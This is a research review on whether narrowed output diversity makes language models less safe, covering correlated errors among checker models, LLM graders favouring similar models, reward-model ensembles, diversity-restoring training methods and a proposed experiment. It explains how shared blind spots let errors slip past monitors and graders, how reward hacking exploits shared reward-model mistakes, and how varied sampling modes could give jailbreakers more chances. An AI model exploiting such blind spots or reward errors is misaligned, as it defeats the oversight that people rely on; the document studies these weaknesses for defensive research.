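If a model gives unsafe answers at a rate of 1 in 1,000, an evaluator who draws 1,000 samples has a 37% chance of seeing none of them. The evaluator needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Measuring the diversity of the answers would not help much, because one unsafe answer among 1,000 appears in only 0.2% of all pairs and barely changes the average distance between answers.

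A failure can become harder to find while doing less harm. Suppose safety training lowers the rate of unsafe answers from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. An evaluator with a thousand samples will now probably miss the problem, but users will receive a hundredth as many unsafe answers. Narrowing is a safety liability here only if people treat a sample with no unsafe answers as proof that the rate is zero, or if the model later receives requests that make the rare answer common. Such false reassurance resembles the evaluation blindness Bajaj describes, except that more samples can always reduce it.

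### Checkers that miss the same errors

A developer who can't rely on differences between a model's repeated answers to reveal errors might ask other models to check its work. Suppose three checkers each miss 5% of errors. If they miss errors independently, all three will miss only 0.0125% of errors (0.05³). If they are identical, all three will miss the same 5%, which is 400 times as many.

Even a modest shared weakness removes most of the benefit of using several checkers. Suppose three checkers each miss 5% of errors. The same 2% of errors fool all three, and each checker independently misses about 3.1% of the rest. Together they miss about 2% of errors, which is 160 times the 0.0125% they would miss if their failures were fully independent. Adding a hundred more checkers with the same weakness would still leave about 2% of errors undetected.

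In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often real models share mistakes. Their data covered 71 models answering about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a public leaderboard, and 349 models answering about 12,000 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

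| Leaderboard | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement expected from random wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to two models' agreement rate, and sharing an architecture added about 8. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after controlling for these shared features. Using models from different companies as checkers therefore helps, but less than one would hope.

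The random baseline makes the similarity look somewhat worse than it is. People who write multiple-choice questions try to include tempting wrong options, so when two careful students working independently both get a question wrong, they would also choose the same answer more than a third of the time. Any mistakes in the answer key could add to the effect for accurate models, because two models that both give the right answer would be marked wrong together. Accurate models also agree on most questions because they are both right, but Kim and colleagues avoid this separate distortion by looking only at questions that both models get wrong.

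For the other dataset, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor matches for the job, so errors may not explain the whole difference. But because the models make similar judgements, an applicant whom one model underrates has less chance of a better rating at another firm than the number of firms suggests.

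Two narrower studies from 2026 found more shared mistakes. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* asked four models 3,000 yes-or-no questions about 300 writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them, or 5.7%. If the models' errors were independent, each model would have to be wrong about 49% of the time to produce that many.

*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) asked models to estimate the effects of variables in statistical problems. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash come from different companies, but their errors across 34 estimates had a correlation of 0.96. Part of the reason was a shared confusion between a variable's overall association with an outcome and its effect when other variables stay fixed. When the researchers removed the part of the errors due to this confusion, the correlations fell on the real datasets, where variables overlapped, but persisted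 in a randomised test. The task is narrow, but the result shows that two models can misunderstand a question in the same way, as well as share a wrong fact.

Changing the form of the answer can make a model's errors less alike. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated programming tasks into formal logical specifications. When both specifications in a pair were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time if they used the same formal language and 21.9% if they used different ones. On a second set of tasks, the figure fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. Using different languages therefore gives an overseer more disagreements that reveal errors, without retraining the model, although most of the shared errors remained on the first set.

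### Models that judge similar models

Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another. A grader without an answer key compares the answer with its own, so a shared error passes as correct. Suppose a model gets 40 questions wrong and the grader would get 15 of those wrong too. If they gave the same wrong answer to 60% of those 15, the agreement rate on HELM, 9 wrong answers would pass, compared with 5 at the chance rate. Kim and colleagues found that graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the grader's own company.

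Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this bias with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Its basic form is

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}},$$

where $c_{obs}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{exp}$ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would. For a simple version that counts only right and wrong, take two models that are each 90% accurate. By chance, they would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they match on 91%, κ is 0.09 divided by 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities a model gives to each option.

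In one experiment, nine models graded other models' written answers to difficult questions, without an answer key. Graders gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). After allowing for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across graders.

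Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models in five bands of accuracy, pairing only models from different developers. More capable models had more similar errors. If this trend continues, graders will be least independent when people most need them, which is when the work is hard for people to check themselves. However, the evidence is correlational. To show that similarity causes the bias, researchers would have to make a grader less similar without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues call an open problem.

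### An "Artificial Hivemind"?

Multiple-choice questions restrict what a model can answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied open requests, such as a request for a motto or a product description. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 prompts. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to a prompt had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may add little diversity if their training overlaps.

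Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". Most of the models' answers compared time to a river, and a second, smaller cluster was about weaving.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined these claims using part of the original data. A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers to the time prompt, but weaving appeared in only 3.3%, and there were many other rare comparisons. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the twelve subjects they tried.

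Schaeffer and colleagues object mainly to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point, but any two sensible replies to the same prompt will be much more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs already had a similarity above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs did, two to three times as many, so some convergence remains after this correction. Neither team collected a usable set of human answers, and people have long compared time to a river too.

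These results show similarity but not correlated failure, because models that use the same metaphor about rivers haven't made an error. The results would matter for oversight if a group of models converged in the same way on a plan or a diagnosis, where a rarer answer might be the right one.

### Reward models with a common weakness

Reward models, the checkers that guide training, can share errors too. Reward hacking occurs when a language model exploits a reward model's mistakes. A natural defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores. If each of *n* reward models has errors of variance σ², and any two have an error correlation of *c*, the error in their average score has variance

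$$\sigma^2\Big(c+\frac{1-c}{n}\Big).$$

Averaging five reward models with independent errors reduces the typical error to 45% of a single model's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error falls only to 77%, and adding more reward models can't bring it below 71%. The errors they share are worse than ordinary noise because training pushes the language model toward answers that all the reward models overrate.

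*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested such groups of reward models. Groups performed better than single reward models, and they worked best when their members were pretrained separately with different random seeds, rather than differing only in the fine-tuning seed. Even separate pretraining did not eliminate reward hacking, because the language model could still exploit errors that every member shared.

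Later work has looked for groups of reward models that need less computing power or are more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several attempts, including groups whose members share most of their network and differ only in the last layer. These resisted reward hacking less well than groups whose members each have a small set of extra trainable weights. The review also describes methods that average the parameters of reward models trained under different conditions. Sharing more of the network saves computing power, but members are then more likely to make the same mistake.

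### Alignment training or shared pretraining?

The brittleness hypothesis holds only if alignment training causes at least some of these shared errors. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause of the convergence open, listing pretraining data, alignment and contamination among the possible causes. These causes can interact, so their effects are hard to separate.

Suppose two base models both get a question wrong, each giving answer A 40% of the time and answers B and C 30% of the time each. Their answers, sampled independently, will match 34% of the time. If alignment training makes both models give A 90% of the time and the others 5% each, they will match about 82% of the time. In this case, alignment training amplifies a slight preference for A that both models acquired in pretraining. But if one developer's training raises A to 90% and the other's raises B to 90%, again with 5% for each remaining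 answer, the models will match only about 9% of the time. Less diversity within each model can therefore raise or lower the agreement between them.

Multiple-choice leaderboards also can't show this loss of diversity if they record only each model's most probable option. Both base models in the example already favour A, so making A more probable narrows their samples without changing the recorded answers. The agreement that Kim and colleagues measured may therefore depend more on which answers models favour than on how strongly they favour them.

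The evidence that alignment training contributes to uniform answers is strongest within a single model. In Liu's comparison, the Qwen base model rarely gave ten matching answers, while its trained version, which had the same pretraining, often did. *The Alignment Paradox* found a similar change in confident errors. The evidence that alignment training makes different models' errors more alike is weaker. Goel and colleagues found that errors were more similar among more capable models, and that this trend was stronger for instruction-tuned models than for base models. This is consistent with a role for alignment training, but developers' use of the same teacher models or public instruction data could also explain it. Those sources can introduce the same errors into different models even when a training method preserves variety.

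Other results suggest that shared errors come partly from pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues compared reward models that differed only in random seed. Models pretrained separately made less similar errors than models that were only fine-tuned separately. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same architecture made more similar errors. Accurate models may also give similar answers because they learn the same facts, and the same popular mistakes, from overlapping text. A developer who wants independent checkers may therefore gain more from using models with different pretraining than from making one model's answers more varied.

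## Does restoring diversity make models safer?

Since about 2024, researchers have developed several ways to raise a model's output diversity. These methods are the closest thing to a direct test of the brittleness hypothesis, because they aim to change diversity itself. But most of their developers wanted better stories, more research ideas or more solutions to a mathematics problem, and they tested for those. As a result, there is much evidence on whether diversity can be restored without losing quality, but very little on safety.

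### How the methods work

*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents GEM, a modified form of supervised fine-tuning. The paper notes that ordinary fine-tuning takes probability from every alternative to the example answer and keeps pushing those alternatives towards zero. GEM takes probability mainly from the alternatives that are currently most likely, so the rare ones lose less. If *p* is the distribution of answers in the training data, the ideal result is proportional to $p^{\beta}$, with β set to 0.7 in the main experiments. A 9-to-1 split in the data then becomes about 4.7 to 1. An answer that never appears in the data still gets zero probability under this formula, so even a perfect version of GEM would not fully make up for a teacher that produces a narrow range of answers.

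Two methods change preference tuning. DivPO, which Lanchantin and colleagues proposed in 2025, samples several answers to a prompt and sets a quality bar. It then takes the rarest answer above the bar as the preferred one and a common, low-quality answer as the rejected one. Soft Preference Learning, by Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), separates the two parts of the KL penalty, as *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) notes in a survey of such methods. One part keeps the model near the reference model, and the other rewards entropy. Giving the entropy its own weight α changes the objective and its optimum to

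$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[r]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\log\pi_{ref}]+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi),\qquad \pi^*\propto\big[\pi_{ref}\,e^{r/\beta}\big]^{\beta/\alpha}.$$

When α equals β, this is ordinary RLHF. When α is twice β, the ratio between any two answers' probabilities is the square root of what it would be under ordinary RLHF, so odds of 55 to 1 fall to 7.4 to 1.

The next two methods add a reward for variety. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) introduces CD-RLHF, which gives the model a bonus for novelty. A small extra network predicts the model's internal state after each new word, and the bonus grows with the prediction error. The bonus applies only when the model chooses a word other than its most probable one, which happens about a fifth of the time. The extra network keeps learning, so the bonus for a choice shrinks as that choice becomes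 familiar.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DARLING, a training method that compares whole answers. A trained classifier identifies which answers to a prompt mean the same thing. Each answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning, and its training reward is this share multiplied by its quality score.

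MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, trains one model to answer under six numbered roles. The system prompt is only "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on. An answer gets a diversity reward based on its distance from the nearest answer given under another role, but only if its quality passes a threshold. Without a role, the model answers in its standard way.

Verbalized Sampling involves no training. It asks the model for several responses together with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to raters' preference for typical text. They argue that a collapsed model asked for one joke returns its most likely joke, but when it is asked for a list with probabilities, the most likely list resembles the distribution of jokes the model learned in pretraining.

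### What the experiments measured

The table gives one representative comparison for each method. The scales differ, so only the change within a cell is meaningful. A dash means the comparison has no figure for that quantity. The table omits Soft Preference Learning because none of these comparisons includes it.

| Method, and what it replaces | Diversity | Quality | Under shift | Harmful responses | Over-refusal |
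|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM, for ordinary SFT | Entropy 0.42 → 0.76 | Chat win rate 24.5% → 24.9% | — | — | — |
| DivPO, for GRPO | Distinct answers 2.1 → 4.3 | Chat win rate 48.7% → 43.5% | — | — | — |
| CD-RLHF, for RLHF (Gemma-2B) | Embedding distance 0.23 → 0.27 | Reward score −1.01 → −0.90 | MT-Bench 5.35 → 5.68 | — | — |
| DARLING, for GRPO | Distinct answers 2.1 → 5.5 | Chat win rate 48.7% → 55.2% | — | — | — |
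| MoDA, for the untrained Qwen3-8B | Embedding distance 0.13 → 0.48 | Seven benchmarks 62.9% → 73.2% | Hypothesis quality 4.03 → 3.80 | — | — |
| Verbalized Sampling, for a direct prompt | Poem diversity 11% → 22% | Factual accuracy 31.0% → 32.9% | — | "Without sacrificing" safety | — |

In the left half of the table, DARLING produced slightly more distinct answers than the Llama-3.1-8B model it started from (5.5 against 5.3), while GRPO more than halved the number. DARLING also won more comparisons on quality. This supports the view that much of the narrowing is avoidable.

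The effect on quality varies with who runs the test, though. In *Forty Shades of Blue*, DARLING barely changed Qwen3-8B's average on seven general benchmarks when used with DARLING's original data (62.7% against 62.9%), but lowered it to 57.9% with a different data mixture.

MoDA's headline diversity score comes from answers given under the six roles, while its benchmark average comes from answers given without a role. The quality of the role-based answers varied. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, MoDA raised the embedding distance between answers to open-ended requests from 0.14 to 0.91, but quality on a second set of open-ended requests fell from 4.90 to 3.39. Jiang and colleagues, using another embedding model, measured about the same distance, 0.91, between answers to *unrelated* prompts.

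In one example, Qwen3-8B was asked six times for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists, and it named *To Kill a Mockingbird* every time. MoDA's six roles named six different books, but some fit the request less well, and four had "night" in the title: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

The right half of the table is nearly empty. The main evaluations of CD-RLHF, DARLING, GEM and MoDA cover summarisation, chat, creative writing, mathematics, code and general knowledge, but they don't test models on a set of harmful requests or measure over-refusal.

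After fine-tuning, the average score on six general benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with ordinary SFT and by 0.3 points with GEM. Li and colleagues argue that preserving diversity makes a model forget less of what it learned in pretraining. But GEM also changed the model's parameters less, and this smaller change could explain both the diversity and the smaller drop in scores, which would fit the common-cause view.

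### A close look at CD-RLHF on MT-Bench

CD-RLHF has the only result in the table that resembles a test of the hypothesis. Sun and colleagues trained four small models on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions, once with ordinary RLHF and once with the novelty bonus. They tested both versions of each model on MT-Bench, which they treat as out-of-distribution. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 scored the answers out of ten.

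| Model | RLHF | CD-RLHF | Gain on first question | Gain on follow-up | CD-RLHF's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 5.35 | 5.68 | +0.65 | 0.00 | 32.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 5.75 | 5.96 | +0.10 | +0.31 | 21.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.71 | 4.18 | +0.45 | +0.47 | 31% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.98 | 6.08 | +0.24 | −0.02 | 32.5% |

All four average scores rose. The win rates, which come from direct comparisons between the two versions, are harder to interpret because the discussion reports them without the ties and losses. Wins outnumber losses only if ties made up more than 56% of comparisons for Gemma-7B, and more than 35% for the two models with win rates of 32.5%.

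The results do include wins, ties and losses for a comparison on familiar inputs, in which GPT-4 judged summaries of Reddit posts by the two versions of Llama-3.2-3B. A reward model had first picked the best of ten summaries from each version. CD-RLHF won 27 times and lost 23 times, with no ties. If the two versions were equally good, CD-RLHF would still lead by at least this much about a third of the time.

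The shift to MT-Bench is also small. UltraFeedback and MT-Bench both consist of ordinary requests to an assistant, and they probably differ less than the Reddit posts and news articles in Kirk and colleagues' experiments. Sun and colleagues call MT-Bench out-of-distribution because UltraFeedback isn't tailored to a specific task, but a general training set should resemble a general test more closely than a specialised one would. The follow-up questions are arguably the least familiar part of the test, since the training used single exchanges, and the average gain on them was about half that on the first questions (0.19 against 0.36). The summarisation data included news articles set aside for a generalisation test, which would have been a larger shift, but Sun and colleagues give no separate result for them.

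It is also doubtful that diversity produced the gains. On MT-Bench, the novelty bonus raised embedding distance by only 0.02 to 0.03, and Llama-3.2-1B had the largest gain in score but the smallest gain in diversity. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but if diversity directly raised scores, the model with the largest gain in one should also have the largest gain in the other. The bonus may have helped the models find better answers by making them explore more during training. The variety of the finished models' outputs would then be a by-product.

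The bonus also did not restore most of the diversity that RLHF had removed. CD-RLHF recovered between 17% and 48% of the difference in embedding distance between the SFT and RLHF models on UltraFeedback, and between 6% and 18% on Reddit summaries. A test that restores so little diversity could easily miss a real effect of diversity on robustness.

### The safety check on Verbalized Sampling

Verbalized Sampling changes diversity without changing the model's weights, which removes many of the confounding factors in the training experiments. On a poetry task, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model after DPO kept 24% of the base model's diversity with direct prompts and 67% with Verbalized Sampling. This adds to the evidence that alignment training often makes alternative outputs less likely without removing the model's ability to produce them.

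The probabilities may contribute little. Asking for five answers without probabilities produced about 60% to 90% of the gain on poems, stories and jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found Verbalized Sampling no better than a plain request for many answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 93% of the possible answers, compared with 87% for the version with probabilities. Another of the paper's prompts slightly favoured Verbalized Sampling.

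Zhang and colleagues report that the method does not sacrifice safety. According to The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique*, they ran more than 350 potentially risky prompts and measured how often the models refused. This is a useful check of whether asking for several answers breaks the safety training, but the hypothesis predicts that safety will improve under unfamiliar conditions, such as a disguised request or a new language.

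What counts as a refusal also matters when a model returns a list, because the user receives every answer and one harmful answer is enough to do damage. If each of five answers had an independent 1% chance of being harmful, 4.9% of lists would contain at least one harmful answer. The answers in a list depend on each other, so the true figure could be much lower, but an average over single answers would still understate the risk to some degree.

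Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests why the check was worth making. They asked GPT-4.1 for plausible but *wrong* solutions to school mathematics problems, which are useful as training data. With a direct prompt, it produced a wrong solution only 34% of the time, mostly because it solved the problem correctly. With Verbalized Sampling, the rate rose to 74%, and to 89% when the model also reasoned step by step. The user wanted wrong solutions and the material was harmless, but the change of format still weakened a strong trained habit. It might also weaken refusal, which is trained too.

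Verbalized Sampling had a smaller drawback on questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state. It raised the share of correct answers that appeared at least once in 100 samples from 10% to 67%, but lowered the share of samples that were correct from about 100% to 96%.

Verbalized Sampling may be more useful for safety as a source of training data. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to generate mathematics problems and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. The model's average score on three benchmarks rose from 27.2% to 32.7% when the problems were generated with Verbalized Sampling, and fell to 26.1% when they were generated with direct prompts. A developer could generate varied harmful requests for safety training in the same way. Any resulting gain in safety would come from training on a wider range of requests, though, and the safer model might still give them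 all the same refusal.

### When variety is raised everywhere

The formulas behind these methods show how a general increase in variety could do harm. For example, a model might refuse a harmful request 999 times in 1,000 after ordinary RLHF. If the developer instead uses Soft Preference Learning with twice the entropy weight, the odds of refusal fall to their square root, from 999 to 1 to about 32 to 1, and the model complies about 3% of the time. The same change applies to every pair of answers, so rare harmful answers, such as a recipe for poison, become more likely along with rare harmless ones, such as an unusual metaphor.

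DARLING's multiplied reward can fail in a different way, by rewarding a rare harmful answer more than common refusals. Suppose a model answers a harmful request eight times, with seven equivalent refusals that the reward model scores at 0.9 and one harmful answer that it scores at 0.3. Each refusal differs from only one of the other seven answers, so its reward is 0.9 × 1/7, or about 0.13. The harmful answer differs from all seven others and keeps its full 0.3. Training would then make the harmful answer more likely, even though the reward model scored it far lower. A score of zero for harmful answers would prevent this, so the danger depends on how low the reward model scores them.

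These are calculations, and nobody has reported DARLING or Soft Preference Learning causing such failures. The nearest experimental evidence concerns quality. In the MoDA experiments, removing the quality reward and training for diversity alone produced the most varied version of the model, but its accuracy under the numbered roles collapsed. A weighted sum of quality and diversity avoided this only when the weight on diversity was small. *Forty Shades of Blue* lists more varied "misleading, unsafe, or unsupported outputs" as a risk, especially in medicine and law.

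Larsen's results at the highest sampling temperature showed that raising variety doesn't always increase compliance. But the safety gain there may have come from less coherent answers, so it is no basis for a safety measure.

### Variety only where it is wanted

Developers can avoid some of these problems by raising diversity selectively. CD-RLHF does this within an answer by giving no bonus for the model's most probable word. When Sun and colleagues gave the bonus at every word, Gemma-2B's summaries became no more varied and their reward score fell from 0.95 to 0.88.

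With MoDA, a user can call on the six roles for a list of hypotheses and leave them out when asking for Einstein's date of birth. *PRISM* (2026) has the same aim, arguing that few existing methods let a user produce diversity on demand. It adds a controllable way to sample different kinds of answer, and reinforcement learning that starts from it keeps more variety in mathematics and code than reinforcement learning that starts from ordinary SFT. With Verbalized Sampling, a user can adjust variety through the prompt, by asking only for answers with a probability below some threshold.

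A setting that restores diversity does not protect a model if an attacker can turn it on. Six roles that each behave a little differently give an attacker six chances to find one that complies with a harmful request. Asking for improbable answers also steers the model towards the part of its output distribution that safety training has tested least.

MoDA's quality threshold offers better protection, at least in principle. In the example with seven refusals, a harmful answer that scored below the threshold would get no reward for being different. The refusals could still get a reward for differing from each other, which is harmless. But MoDA sets the threshold for each prompt from five answers by the starting model, beginning with the worst of the five. The threshold is therefore lowest for requests on which the starting model sometimes gave a bad answer, and when those requests are harmful,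 they most need a strict threshold. A developer could replace it with a fixed rule that any harmful answer fails.

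## Experiments that would decide the question

A decisive experiment would change how varied a model's acceptable answers are, keep everything else the same, and measure safety on unfamiliar requests. No published study appears to have done this, though the literature is growing quickly and may contain one. Several studies come close, and their gaps show what a better design would need to control.

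### Near misses

The domain-shift study by Karouzos and colleagues has the closest design, but they measured diversity only on summaries, so their results can't show whether the models with more varied answers were safer.

In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) changed variety more directly by rewarding models for answers with low token-level entropy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from resisting 84.3% of jailbreak attempts to resisting 99.1%. This isn't clear evidence that uniformity makes models safer, because the reward also favoured refusing. Before the training, the model's average entropy per token was 0.48 in safe replies and 1.16 in harmful ones, so its most certain answer to a harmful request was usually a refusal. To isolate the effect of diversity, an experiment would have to compare models that differ in diversity but refuse familiar requests equally often.

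In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions, then on another 10,000 harmless ones. Some versions learned stock refusals, while others learned safe answers that explained what was wrong with each request. The table gives harmful-response rates on AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, averaged over three seeds.

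| Base model | Safe answers in training | Before harmless training | After | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stock refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Written for each request | 28.8% | 58.7% | 29.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Stock refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% | 62.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Written for each request | 10.5% | 70.1% | 59.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Stock refusals | 41.9% | 79.8% | 38.0 |
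| Llama-3-8B | Written for each request | 35.1% | 60.6% | 25.5 |

The models with request-specific answers were safer at both points, but they had also started out safer. Only Llama clearly lost less safety during the harmless training, while Qwen lost more.

The two kinds of answer also differ in more than variety. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly each kind pushes a model's output layer to change in training, using the size of the gradient on four harmful requests. It was 58.6 for a stock refusal, 54.4 for an unrelated fixed sentence and 7.3 for request-specific answers. A single explanatory refusal, repeated for every request, scored 26.2. It is as uniform as the stock refusal, so more than half of the drop from 58.6 to 7.3 occurred without any added variety. Zhang and colleagues say that these measurements do not separate the effects of an answer's length, its relevance to the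 request and its closeness to the model's usual language.

### A proposed main experiment

In this proposed experiment, a laboratory would take one base model with public training data, such as Olmo 3 7B, and fine-tune it on answers from several teacher models so that its outputs start out varied. It would then train many copies of this checkpoint by reinforcement learning, using the same requests and reward model and changing only one number between copies.

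For each request, a copy writes a group of answers. Let $r_i$ be the reward model's score for answer *i*. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the answer is acceptable, meaning harmless and above a fixed quality bar, and 0 if it is not. Let $d_i$ be the share of the other acceptable answers that differ from it in meaning, and $\bar d$ the average of $d_i$ over the acceptable answers. The copy trains on

$$R_i=r_i+\lambda\,a_i\,(d_i-\bar d).$$

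The experiment would vary λ, which rewards variety when positive, penalises it when negative, and gives ordinary training at zero. Training at five values of λ (two negative, zero and two positive) would produce copies of the model whose outputs range from collapsed to unusually varied.

Suppose all eight answers to a medical question are acceptable, but six recommend one treatment and two recommend another. Each of the six differs from 2 of the 7 other answers, and each of the two differs from 6 of the 7, so the average fraction, $\bar d$, is 0.43. With λ at 0.5, the common answers lose 0.07 each and the rare ones gain 0.21 each. These adjustments add up to zero because the formula subtracts $\bar d$. Without that subtraction, every acceptable answer would receive a bonus that harmful answers could not, so a larger λ would amount to stronger safety training.

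The factor $a_i$ guards against a danger that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*. If a model answers a request safely with probability *p*, a group of *G* answers contains both safe and unsafe ones with probability

$$P_{mix}=1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

For *p* = 0.01 and *G* = 8, the chance that a group contains at least one safe answer is only 7.7%. In an all-unsafe group, the safety reward gives GRPO no signal, so only the KL penalty and any entropy bonus still affect the model. If every answer within the model's reach is unsafe, the optimum becomes proportional to $\pi_{ref}^{\alpha}$, where α is the KL weight divided by the sum of the KL and entropy weights. With equal weights, α is one half, and the odds between two unsafe answers move from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1. The model is no safer, and its unsafe answers are more varied. Chen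 and colleagues saw this pattern in training, where unsafe answers to difficult requests stayed common and grew more diverse. The proposed formula gives an all-unsafe group no diversity bonus.

A sixth set of copies would receive the same bonuses shuffled at random among the acceptable answers, so their rewards would be equally noisy but would not favour variety. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) also includes a shuffled control. It measures its suspected cause, a score for the model's internal representations, and the attack success rate at 20 checkpoints. Late in training the score fell from 0.241 to 0.196 and the attack success rate rose from 15.4% to 17.8%. Such a reversal is useful because two quantities that merely drift with training time would not change direction together, so researchers could also record diversity and harmful responses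 at every checkpoint.

Before testing safety, the laboratory would have to confirm that changing λ had changed output diversity as intended. CD-RLHF recovered less than half of the diversity that RLHF had removed, and if such a small change failed to improve safety, that would be weak evidence that diversity doesn't matter. The laboratory could reasonably require the most varied copies to keep at least 80% of the starting checkpoint's semantic diversity among acceptable answers, and the least varied copies to keep less than 30%.

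### Keeping the copies comparable

The copies should also match in the quality of their answers and in how often they refuse familiar harmful requests. Researchers should set the required quality and refusal rate in advance, test each copy at the first checkpoint that reaches both, and report every run that never does. This is safer than training many copies and keeping only those that happen to match, because the discarded runs might be the ones in which diversity did the most harm or good. The researchers should also publish the comparison without matching, because if diversity makes a model safer on familiar requests too, matching would hide part of the benefit.

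The experiment should separately measure how far each copy drifts from the starting checkpoint, since drift is one of the suspected common causes. Strongly positive and strongly negative values of λ should both increase drift. If drift makes the models less safe, copies at both extremes should be less safe than those in the middle. If the loss of diversity makes them less safe, harmful responses should fall steadily as λ rises.

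Giving every copy the same data would not help if the copies learned the wrong behaviour from it. Using a language model as judge, Kumar and colleagues found that 82.2% of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF, a popular safety dataset, were unsafe, because raters had only picked the less harmful of two answers. In another dataset, HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe. The laboratory would have to filter out such pairs before training the reward model.

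### What a test under shift has to catch

A model whose outputs narrow during training can lose all its ability on inputs left out of that training, as Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) show in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They taught a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to respond to multiple-choice questions as one of two personas. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. At first the model adopted each persona about half the time. They then applied reinforcement learning only to questions labelled A. Averaged over five seeds, accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, because the model now adopted the Alice persona almost every time.

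This experiment implements the earlier two-strategy example and proves that narrowing can cause failure under a shift. It does not show that ordinary alignment training has this effect, because Barzdukas and colleagues built each guise to fail under one label. If a third guise had answered under both labels, the model might have narrowed to that one without harm.

The questions under the two labels were identical, so harder questions could not explain the drop to zero. A safety test can likewise present each harmful request in both a familiar and a shifted form. The sampling temperature also matters. Barzdukas and colleagues scored accuracy at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token, and later realised that this had magnified small imbalances between Alice and Bob. At temperature 1, accuracy under label A doubled from 30% to 60%, in line with Alice's share of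 the answers. Testing only at temperature 0 would remove the variety that an experiment on diversity is meant to study.

In another version, the labels were years. The model learned three guises, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions repaired performance for that year, and then training on 2026 questions did the same for 2026, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero throughout. Developers who keep fixing the latest failure may learn little about the next one. The proposed experiment should hold out one kind of shift until all design choices are final.

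In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied a different attempt to improve generalisation. Alignment midtraining continues a base model's pretraining on documents that describe how it should behave. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens of text about an invented charter for assigning crews to trade runs. They then trained it on the task with 8,192 examples in which following the charter and minimising cost led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%.

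The two models looked much the same in conversation. Their knowledge of the charter was about equal, and they were about equally likely to say they preferred following rules to making a profit. A safety test therefore has to score what a model does with a task, since its conduct can change while its statements about itself stay the same. The result also shows that a small amount of stray data could outweigh an effect of diversity.

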